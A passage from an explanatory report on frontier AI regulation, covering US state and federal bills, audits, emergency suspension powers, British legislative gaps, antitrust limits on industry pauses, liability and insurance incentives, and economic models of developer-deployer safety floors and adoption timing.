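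Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and it requires annual audits of large frontier developers from the start of 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, while the other two laws rely mainly on companies' own accounts of their conduct.

### Trust but verify

The experts Newsom convened after his veto set out the reasoning behind SB 53 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and summed up their approach as "trust but verify". A November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Ziosi and eleven others explains this approach as an answer to the evidence dilemma. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws.

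SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law includes no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

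A law that holds companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to make vague ones. A company that promises its filters will stop 99% of dangerous requests breaks the law if they stop 97%, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to use "appropriate" filters. A legislature can fix this by setting minimum contents for a framework, including measurable thresholds.

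Singer and colleagues see three tasks for California: strengthening the supply of people and organisations that can evaluate models, making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. Such automation would put particular strain on a law based on periodic reports. At the doubled pace in Anthropic's example, computing power and better algorithms would together bring a threefold gain between one quarterly summary of internal risks and the next, so officials would be reading about models that were already far out of date.

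These conclusions deserve some weight, though the group was close to its subject. Since finishing the work, one writer has joined the California office that receives the incident reports and another Anthropic.

### Compulsory audits in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a federal bill that would go further. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would combine disclosure, audits and an emergency power. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

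| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Report on each new model and on critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Follow a published framework that meets federal minimum requirements; have an annual audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Accept continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

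The spending test improves on California's test, which applies the full duties only to companies with high revenue. But a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would still fall outside the upper levels, even if it used dangerous models internally.

The annual audit would check whether a company has complied with its duties. The verification organisation would have the harder job of judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it could demand unredacted records at any time. A new official in the Commerce Department would license these organisations, and Congress's audit office would report each year on their independence. The developer would still choose and hire its own verifier, so the bill would fix only part of the problem researchers found in Gujarat. Fines for breaking the audit or verification rules could reach $1 million per violation per day.

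The bill considers risk mitigation acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test resembles the B − H part of the formula for efficient deployment, but it requires only that the result be positive. Suppose a model brings $10 billion of benefit and $9 billion of expected harm, and a $100 million safeguard would halve the harm. The model passes without the safeguard, although adding it would leave society $4.4 billion better off. A better test would also require every precaution that is worth its cost.

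LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in September. If it hasn't passed when Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Compulsory government testing

Audits leave the checking of AI systems to private firms, but a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give part of that job to the federal government. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Any developer whose system exceeds a computing threshold would have to take part before selling it, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan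 moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that the two senators pressed congressional leaders in September 2026 to hold a vote on their AI bill.

A law can require developers to have a model tested without requiring the model to pass. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill makes participation in testing a condition of release, which guarantees officials the access that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) now has to ask for, but a terrible result wouldn't by itself block the model. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposed federal framework couldn't block a deployment either, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out.

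Microsoft called for compulsory testing in December 2026. It wants governments to test the most advanced models before release and to set the standards for safety and robustness. The results should determine which releases may go ahead and with which safeguards. Microsoft also wants legislators to create powers for officials in advance. Officials could first demand more information or testing and then, if necessary, restrict access to resources such as computing power or allow stronger public control. For AI that does AI research, the limits would tighten as the systems worked more independently.

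Microsoft's support makes it harder to dismiss compulsory testing as a demand from people hostile to the industry. But the company also has commercial reasons to support it, because it sells AI to businesses and governments that want assurance, and the requirement would cover only the most advanced models, many of which other companies build. Those reasons don't make the proposal wrong, but the definition of "most advanced" would need close attention.

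### A duty of care

A duty of care requires a developer to take reasonable steps against a kind of harm but, unlike the tools described so far, doesn't specify the steps. Senate negotiators discussed such a duty in September 2026, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Companies with the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

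A general duty of care covers dangers nobody had thought of when the law was written. A company that ran hacking tests with an open internet connection might breach it, even if no rule mentioned test environments. But nobody knows what counts as reasonable until a court decides, perhaps years later. Judges usually look to the industry's normal practice, which may be poor in a young industry. A duty of care therefore works better alongside detailed standards. It also overlaps with civil liability, under which victims sue for compensation.

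The main dispute was over who runs the tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Republican negotiators, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, had published no bill text by mid-September, and two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

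### Licences and emergency orders

Companies can usually sell a product unless someone stops them, but a licensing system requires them to get permission first. The campaign group ControlAI proposes a regulator that would use a three-tiered licensing system to oversee frontier models before, during and after development. The regulator would also ban some abilities, including unauthorised replication and autonomous self-improvement. This is the most demanding of the American proposals discussed here, and it would require the regulator to recognise those abilities before a model showed them in public.

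The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach. It lets developers release models without permission but gives the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model. The steps are as follows:

1. A verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without such a referral.
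2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The company gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. This order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order needs a full written finding. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

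A company that defies an order risks fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance is a crime. Because orders expire, it is hard for an official to ban a model quietly and indefinitely. But if a danger took a year to fix, officials would have to issue several orders in a row, each open to challenge.

A catastrophic risk under the bill involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, and the danger must be present or impending. The break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage, so it probably wouldn't have justified an order unless officials had found signs that much worse was coming. This high threshold suits a power meant for emergencies, but it leaves officials with only the slower tools for a wide range of harmful models.

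### Federal law and state law

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws on a subject. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, which are audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Its official summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate how deployers and users apply AI, and state attorneys general could opt in to enforcing parts of the act.

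One set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. For now the saving would be modest, because the three state laws are similar enough for a company to use much of the same framework for all three. The saving would grow if more states passed laws with conflicting requirements.

In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Congress to set minimum standards that states can add to, rather than replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The FRONTIER Act isn't weaker on most points, since it has audits, an emergency power and larger fines. But the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises it for leaving out the whistleblower protections in the earlier draft. An employee could report a danger through the bill's confidential channel and then lose their job. This seems a serious omission, because whistleblowing is one of the few ways to learn what a company has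 hidden from its auditor.

Another risk is that state duties could end before the federal rules are ready, leaving developers temporarily subject to neither. The new federal official would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks and the licensing rules for verifiers. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal rules are working.

### Ten gaps in British law

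Britain's AISI is one of the world's best-known AI testing bodies, but the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses that AISI isn't a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI's assessment differs from the company's.

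The committee's ten gaps match most of the tools in the table:

- *Standards:* no definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds.
- *Information:* no compulsory incident reporting, and too little protection for whistleblowers.
- *Checks:* no legal power for officials to get access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no duty to produce evidence of safety before release.
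- *Control:* too few limits on training, containment and internal use, no power to restrict or halt deployment, and weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.
- *Redress:* inadequate liability and remedies.

It suggests that five approaches may have to work together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Parliament can't do all of this at once. Access to models and incident reporting should come early, because a power to halt deployment is of little use to officials who can't examine the model. Since most leading developers are foreign, Britain would also have to make these duties a condition of access to its market.

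### Should a release need approval?

The best argument for requiring approval is that some harm can't be undone. In the earlier example of a model with a possible $50 billion flaw, further testing averted $600 million of expected harm. Suppose a regulator's review averts the same amount but takes two months and costs $400 million in lost benefit. The licence then brings a net gain of $200 million. But if the harm would build up evenly over a year and the government shuts down a hosted model after three months, it averts $750 million of expected harm without delaying any release. In that case the emergency power does better than the licence.

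The answer changes if the weights are public or the harm comes all at once. In those cases a shutdown prevents no harm, while the licence still gains $200 million. This supports requiring approval for open-weight releases above a capability threshold and for models that could help cause a sudden disaster, but not for every new chatbot. The answer also depends on the government noticing the harm in time, which is an optimistic assumption unless monitoring and incident reporting improve.

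Another argument for binding approval is that voluntary promises are weak. Anthropic removed the language in its policy that implied a pause, and both Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly declined to let AISI test new models. Opponents can answer that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without being ordered to, and that a law like SB 53 can enforce promises without requiring permission. But SB 53 also lets a company weaken its promises if it explains the change. Compulsory minimum requirements would deal with this problem without requiring a regulator to approve each release.

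One argument for lighter rules is that requiring approval delays safe models along with dangerous ones. A legislature could limit the delay by letting a release go ahead if the regulator doesn't answer within, say, 30 days. A regulator short of staff might then reject models it hadn't had time to test, so a deadline helps only if the legislature also funds enough staff to meet it.

Governments may also lack the expertise to decide well. Even the EU began enforcement with a small evaluation unit, and the Institute for Security and Technology objects that key parts of OpenAI's proposed federal framework rely on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. Microsoft replies that governments can build on methods already used in industry, as long as they keep the final decision. That is the quickest route, but it gives the companies under review a large part in designing the test. For now, the lack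 of expertise is the most convincing objection to general licensing. It is a weaker objection to compulsory access, which is how officials would gain that expertise.

Rules can also protect established companies, because a review that costs every developer the same is a greater burden on small ones. Thresholds exempt most small firms, and the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise them as frontier models become more expensive. The Act's summary does not mention a power to lower them. If better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

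Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer fully. An American licence wouldn't bind Moonshot in Beijing, and anyone can download the weights of its models. The United States could apply its rules to every model sold there, as the EU does in its own market, but this would mainly affect hosted services. However, a company can continue its research while a release is delayed, and rivals can't train their models on the answers of a model they can't access. A short review would therefore reduce a technical lead by less than the length of the delay, while a long pause in training would reduce it much more.

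### Agreements between companies and between countries

If legislators don't act, companies might agree among themselves to slow down, a possibility Sam Altman discussed with OpenAI's staff in September. American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to hold back their best products looks like an agreement to restrict supply. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

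Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 a professional society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. It had also held in 1940 that informal approval from officials doesn't make an illegal agreement legal, so a company can't assume that the White House accord protects it. A court might be more lenient towards a narrow safety standard than towards a joint pause, but few companies would want to risk a lawsuit to find out.

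Companies can still lawfully pause on their own or lobby together for a law. Sharing test methods or news of security flaws is usually less legally risky than agreeing to pause, because each company remains free to decide when to release its models. Antitrust law is useful here because a cartel could easily describe higher prices and fewer products as caution. Congress could permit specific safety agreements under supervision, or require the same precautions of every company so that rivals wouldn't need to agree on them.

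Governments can make agreements with one another more freely, but so far they have mostly issued declarations. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on the subject when it leads the G20 in 2027. Such a declaration states what governments intend but doesn't change any country's law, and a government that ignores it faces embarrassment at most.

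A binding treaty would need precise duties, ratification and usually new national laws. It would also need a way to catch cheating, which might require hardware inspections and tamper-evident records that aren't ready yet. Countries could begin with duties that are easier to check, such as warning one another about serious incidents.

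## Liability, insurance and which firm should bear the duties

Liability law makes a company pay for harm after it happens. A company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the harm, and it can choose the precautions itself, so officials don't need to know the right ones in advance. But this works only if victims can prove their case and the company can afford to pay.

### Negligence and strict liability

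Under a negligence rule, injured people get compensation only if they show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was.

Suppose a developer can spend $300 million on safeguards that would cut the chance of its model causing $100 billion of harm over the next year from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguards would reduce expected harm by $500 million, so society would be $200 million better off after paying for them. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay the full $100 billion would buy the safeguards, because they would save it $500 million in expected compensation.

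The developer would also buy the safeguards under a negligence rule, provided that the court knew about them. An American test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge treats a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. A developer that skipped the safeguards would therefore expect to pay $1 billion in damages, while one that bought them would owe nothing.

Even with the safeguards, the model causes $500 million of expected harm. The developer pays for this harm under strict liability, but the victims bear it under negligence. If the model earns the developer $700 million and benefits nobody else, the $300 million safeguards and the remaining harm cost more than the model is worth, so the developer shouldn't release it. Under negligence, the developer would release it anyway and keep $400 million. Strict liability is therefore better at discouraging products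 that are too dangerous even when their makers are careful. It also means judges don't have to decide what reasonable care is for a frontier model.

Strict liability can also discourage useful products, because a developer pays for all the harm but customers and others get much of the benefit. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a finding that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

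Under either rule, victims have to show what caused their loss. This may be very hard if a criminal used three companies' models in one attack and the companies hold the logs. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

### When a firm cannot pay

If the developer has only $20 billion to lose, a $100 billion disaster costs it $20 billion and leaves the victims with the other $80 billion. Under strict liability, cutting the risk of that disaster from 1% to 0.5% then saves the developer only $100 million in expected losses. It won't spend $300 million to do that, although the lower risk would save society an expected $500 million.

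The table shows how much the developer would save in expected compensation by buying the $300 million safeguards.

| What the developer could lose | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| $40 billion | $200 million | $400 million |
| $60 billion | $300 million | $600 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |

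Safeguards save a developer more under negligence because a careful developer escapes liability, while under strict liability it still pays if the disaster happens. Under negligence, the safeguards are worth buying for a developer with more than $30 billion to lose, but under strict liability the threshold is $60 billion. Negligence therefore works better for a developer with $40 billion to lose, if courts can recognise proper care. Neither rule gives a developer with $20 billion to lose enough reason to buy the safeguards.

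Some of the largest technology companies have far more than $60 billion to lose, so limited assets are a bigger problem with smaller developers. But a large company may try to limit its liability by putting risky work in a subsidiary with few assets.

Contracts can also move liability to a firm that is less able to pay. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that caps on suppliers' liability push the remaining risk onto the businesses that deploy AI, and from them onto consumers. A retailer with only $50 million to lose has little reason to spend heavily on preventing a much larger loss, and it can't retrain the model.

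### How compulsory insurance could help

Suppose the law required the developer to insure against the full $100 billion. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $1 billion without the safeguards and $500 million with them. The developer would then spend $300 million on the safeguards to save $500 million in premiums, even if it had only $20 billion of its own.

Partial cover could also be enough. With $40 billion of insurance on top of its own $20 billion, the developer would save $200 million in premiums and $100 million in its own expected losses by adding the safeguards. Together, these savings would just cover the cost of the safeguards.

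This works only if the premium depends on how careful the developer is. If the insurer can't see the safeguards and charges $750 million with or without them, a fully insured developer saves nothing by buying them, and it loses even the $100 million incentive it had without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. Victims would still be better off after a disaster, because somebody could pay them, but the disaster would be no less likely.

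Insurers have reasons to look for safeguards. The Institute for Law and AI explains that lower risk lets insurers charge lower premiums, which attract customers, and that once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from every accident it helps prevent. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that monitor how people drive. American fire insurers founded the body that still writes many of the country's fire codes, and car insurers fund crash tests that have shaped vehicle design for decades.

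Fires and car crashes are common enough for insurers to learn from past claims. If each of a dozen frontier developers had a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, the industry would have one about every eight years, or about every 17 years if they all halved their risk. An insurer would have to wait too long to tell from claims whether one developer had become safer, so it would need other evidence, such as independent audits.

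CSIS proposes an AI incident database at NIST, modelled on the confidential reporting system in aviation, to help supply the missing data. The database should help most with frequent, moderate losses, such as those caused by bad advice from chatbots, and much less with disasters that haven't happened yet.

Another obstacle is that many policyholders may suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of making a $10 million claim. If their failures are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, costing $100 million, and will almost never face more than 25, so $250 million would cover them. If they all use the same model and one flaw affects everyone, the insurer has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now needs $10 billion available. CSIS compares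 this kind of risk to terrorism or a pandemic, and notes that no insurer has yet priced it credibly.

### The insurance market in 2026

Most businesses still hold insurance policies that don't mention AI, because insurers wrote them before AI use spread. CSIS reports general agreement that these policies cover AI. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a warning that not mentioning AI could lead to disputed claims. Both may be right, since insurers have more reason to argue about wording when a claim is large.

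Insurers have been getting permission to explicitly exclude AI from their policies. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants and says that some exclusions took effect as early as January.

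Some of the wording is very broad. W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including in products that merely incorporate it, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Read literally, that could exclude a claim over a contract that a lawyer had checked with AI. Insurers with permission to exclude AI don't have to do so, and AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

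A few specialist insurers are moving the other way. In June 2026 CFC added explicit AI cover to seven lines of insurance. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. Before offering cover, Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their AI. Such scrutiny could make premiums reflect how careful customers are. But these specialist products cover at most $25–50 million per customer. A $50 million policy may be enough for a hospital's chatbot, but in the developer's case the safeguards would reduce a fair premium for that much cover by only $250,000.

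Frontier developers can't buy anything close to full cover either. CSIS reports that OpenAI's cover is capped at roughly $300 million. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic's prospectus also warns that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

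A law requiring $40 billion of cover would set the minimum at more than 130 times what OpenAI reportedly has. If nobody sold such a policy, the requirement would amount to a ban. A legislature that wants compulsory insurance has to start with much smaller amounts, which would help compensate victims of ordinary accidents but do little to prevent catastrophes.

CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of American AI deployment. That seems premature, because CSIS itself says that existing policies generally still cover AI. It also says that cyber insurers decided what corporate security looked like in practice, but that their market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. If AI insurance develops the same way, insurers may ask customers sensible questions without being able to check the answers.

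Several proposals try to avoid this. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should make good risk management a condition of full cover instead of excluding AI. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to verify companies' controls. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI, and require frontier companies that sell to the public sector to have explicit AI cover. The public-sector requirement is a good place to start because it would create demand for AI insurance without forcing every company to buy it.

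For the largest losses, CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop like the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents. Under that act, reactor operators buy private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, they all contribute to a second layer. A similar scheme for AI would give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. But if contributions didn't depend on how careful each developer was, the scheme would have the same flaw as the flat $750 million premium.

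### How a rule for one firm can backfire

A developer and a deployer both affect how safe a product is, so legislators have to decide which of them should bear the duties. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a simple game to show how regulating the deployer can make the product less safe, even though the deployer knows whether it will screen patients or correct spelling.

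The developer moves first and brings the technology to safety level *b₀*. The deployer then raises it to *b₁*. Safer products earn more, and the two firms share the revenue. Their payoffs are:

Developer: *d·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²*

Deployer: *(1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²*

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, *d* is the developer's share, and *c₀* and *c₁* set the cost of safety work for each firm. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. Either firm can decline to take part, in which case both earn nothing.

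In this example, *d* = 0.5, *r* = 2 and both costs are 1. The developer then earns *b₁ − b₀²* and the deployer earns *b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²*. The revenue share stays fixed here, although in the paper the firms bargain over it once they know the rules.

With no rules, the developer has to predict how much safety the deployer will add, because the deployer chooses last. If the deployer adds *x* to the developer's safety level, *b₀*, it earns *b₀ + x − x²*. This is highest when 1 − 2*x* = 0, so the deployer adds 0.5 whatever the developer has done. The developer therefore expects to earn *b₀* + 0.5 − *b₀²*, which is highest when *b₀* is also 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each firm earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

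**A floor of 0.9 on the deployer** lowers safety from 1.0 to 0.9, even though the product was already safer than the rule requires. If the developer invests nothing, the deployer would prefer to invest 0.5 but must invest 0.9 to meet the floor. It then earns 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, which is still better than walking away. The developer earns 0.9, more than the 0.75 it could get by investing 0.5 as before, so it invests nothing.

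Any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 has this effect. If the developer invests nothing, it earns an amount equal to the floor, so it prefers to keep investing when the floor is below 0.75. When the floor is above 1.0, the deployer would lose money by doing all the work, so the developer has to contribute.

**Floors of 0.6 on the developer and 1.2 on the deployer.** Starting from 0.6, the deployer would prefer to stop at 1.1 but must reach 1.2, so it adds 0.6 and earns 1.2 − 0.36 = 0.84. The developer gains nothing by going slightly above 0.6, because the deployer would still stop at 1.2, and going much further would cost more than it earned. The developer therefore stays at 0.6 and also earns 1.2 − 0.36 = 0.84. The product is safer and both firms earn more than they would without rules.

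The table adds two cases in which only one firm faces its floor.

| Rule | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Deployer must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Deployer must reach 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer 0.6, deployer 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

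A strict rule for the deployer alone also raises safety to 1.2, but the developer does just enough to keep the deployer in business and takes all the profit. A deployer with other options would probably leave the market.

The firms don't choose the better outcome by themselves because neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. If the developer invested 0.6, the deployer could stop at 1.1 and earn 0.85 instead of 0.84. That would leave the developer with 0.74, less than it earns without an agreement. Floors on both firms make the agreement binding, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

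### How far the model applies

Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak safety floor on the deployer alone will backfire. They also prove that there are always slightly higher floors on both firms that would leave both better off. They then simulated 49,686 versions of a game in which the firms choose performance as well as safety, and found cases of both effects.

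Bargaining can change the result. In the example with the 0.9 floor, a developer with share *d* earns 1.8*d* by investing nothing and 2*d* − *d²* by investing as it would without rules. It earns more by investing nothing only if its share is above a fifth. A deployer that anticipated this could therefore insist on 80% of the revenue, and safety would stay at 1.0. In the paper's own bargaining example, the floor still backfires under several standard theories of bargaining, but that floor is only just below the unregulated level.

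The most important assumption is that customers pay for safety. This is reasonable when safety means that a medical tool gives fewer wrong answers. But customers have little reason to pay extra for protection against a bioweapon attack on strangers, so without rules firms may invest almost nothing in it, leaving little safety for a weak rule to reduce. Backfiring is therefore a greater danger for ordinary product quality than for the catastrophic risks that most frontier laws address.

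In the model, the deployer can also make up for anything the developer leaves out. A hospital can check a chatbot's answers, but it can't stop thieves from copying the chatbot's weights. If only the developer can do a job, a rule for the deployer either forces the developer to do it or keeps the product off the market. The model also assumes that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the floor perfectly, which is far from true of frontier AI models.

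Finally, a developer usually sells one model to many deployers. If only hospitals had to meet a safety floor, the developer would have little reason to neglect safety that its other customers also paid for. But in one of the paper's examples, a developer supplies three deployers, and a floor on the deployers alone still lowers safety in two of their markets.

The model is a good argument against regulating deployers alone, but a legislature can't use it to decide where to set the floors. Laufer argues in Fast Company Middle East that debates about which single firm is best placed to prevent harm miss the point, because a rule for one firm changes what the others do. Liability has the same effect. If victims can sue only the deployer, the developer can leave the safety work to the deployer. If victims can sue both, each has a reason to be careful, but the firms may still use contracts to shift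 the cost onto whichever has less bargaining power.

### When slower adoption is better

Even if every firm took proper care, society might still adopt AI too quickly to learn about its dangers first. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) examine when the benefits of delaying adoption outweigh the drawbacks. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the new technology can't switch back.

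In a simplified form that matches their numerical example, a sector should adopt when

*N − O > p × [O/(i − g) + (D − 1)·N/(i − G)]*

*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, *G* and *g* are their growth rates, and *i* is the discount rate, which sets how much less future output counts. *D* is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of *N*. The left side is what the sector gains today. On the right, *p* is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck, and the brackets contain the value of everything it would then lose.

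Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average (a 5% chance each year), and half of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. That makes *p* 0.5% at first (20% × 5% × 50%). If the discount rate is 4% and the old technology grows by 2% a year, a sector where *D* is 1 should wait until the new technology is 25% better than the old one. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, a sector where *D* is 3 should wait until it is more than four times as good.

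The required lead shrinks as time passes without a disaster, because people become more confident that the technology is safe. After 20 years without one, the 20% falls to about 8%. The best adoption path therefore starts slowly and speeds up, reaching full adoption after about 40 years in the example.

Surprisingly, it takes almost 60 years if the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate. With growth of 3.8% and a discount rate of 4%, the formula divides future damage by 0.2%. A discount rate of 5% would raise that divisor to 1.2% and make the damage term five-sixths smaller. The figures of 40 and 60 years are therefore illustrations rather than a timetable.

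The argument for waiting also needs several conditions:

- *Some adoption is irreversible.* If every sector could switch back at once, adopting early would carry no lasting cost.
- *Faster growth makes damage worse.* The surprising result holds only where damage is larger than the technology's output. Where damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.
- *Waiting teaches people something.* In the model, society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

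Firms that count only part of the damage adopt too early, just as the developer with $20 billion to lose takes too little care. A tax on using the technology could correct this if it equalled the expected damage that each firm ignores. The government would collect the tax before any disaster, so unlike a damages award, it wouldn't depend on the firm surviving. But the right tax differs between sectors, and a uniform tax can't change the order in which they adopt. A government could instead let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make the most dangerous ones wait.

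Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, object that taxes on harm are inadequate when developers and regulators disagree about the risk, because the regulator can't observe what developers expect. They propose that a regulator first decide whether a system needs a limited trial, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. This is similar to a staged release in which the regulator makes the final decision.

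Gans questions whether people learn enough by waiting, since they would learn nothing about any harms that appear only in real use. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and also causes damage of 4 in each period. Adopting it in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. But if full use reveals whether it is harmful, people can then drop it if it is and keep it if it isn't, which gives the second period an expected value of 0.7. The expected total is +0.5, so they should adopt it at once despite the expected loss in the first period.

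If they can't go back, early adoption has an expected value of −0.4, and waiting is better. Gans finds that even when adoption is irreversible, a limited early rollout can be worthwhile if the outlook is only slightly unfavourable, because people learn from it.

Tests can reveal a model's hacking ability before any customer uses it, but the effect of chatbots on how children learn may become clear only after years of use in schools. Gans's argument supports early but limited use of hosted models. The argument is much weaker for open-weight models with dangerous abilities, because nobody can recall them.

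## Evidence on whether governance changes company conduct

Frameworks, audits and laws are worthwhile only if they change how companies behave, and researchers have only begun to test whether they do. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) reviewed the methods that governments around the world use to assess AI systems, and found that these methods often lack quality checks of their own and can create false confidence.

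### Promises, disclosures, conduct and harm

Studies of governance measure four different things, which are easy to confuse. The table uses the earlier example of a company whose filters are supposed to stop 99% of dangerous requests.

| What a study measures | Example | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | The company's framework commits it to stopping 99% | Published policies |
| Disclosures | The company reports a test in which its filters stopped 99.4% | Company reports |
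| Conduct | The filters that customers use stop 97% | Inspections and outside tests |
| Harm | Criminals carry out attacks with the model's help | Victims, police and incident reports |

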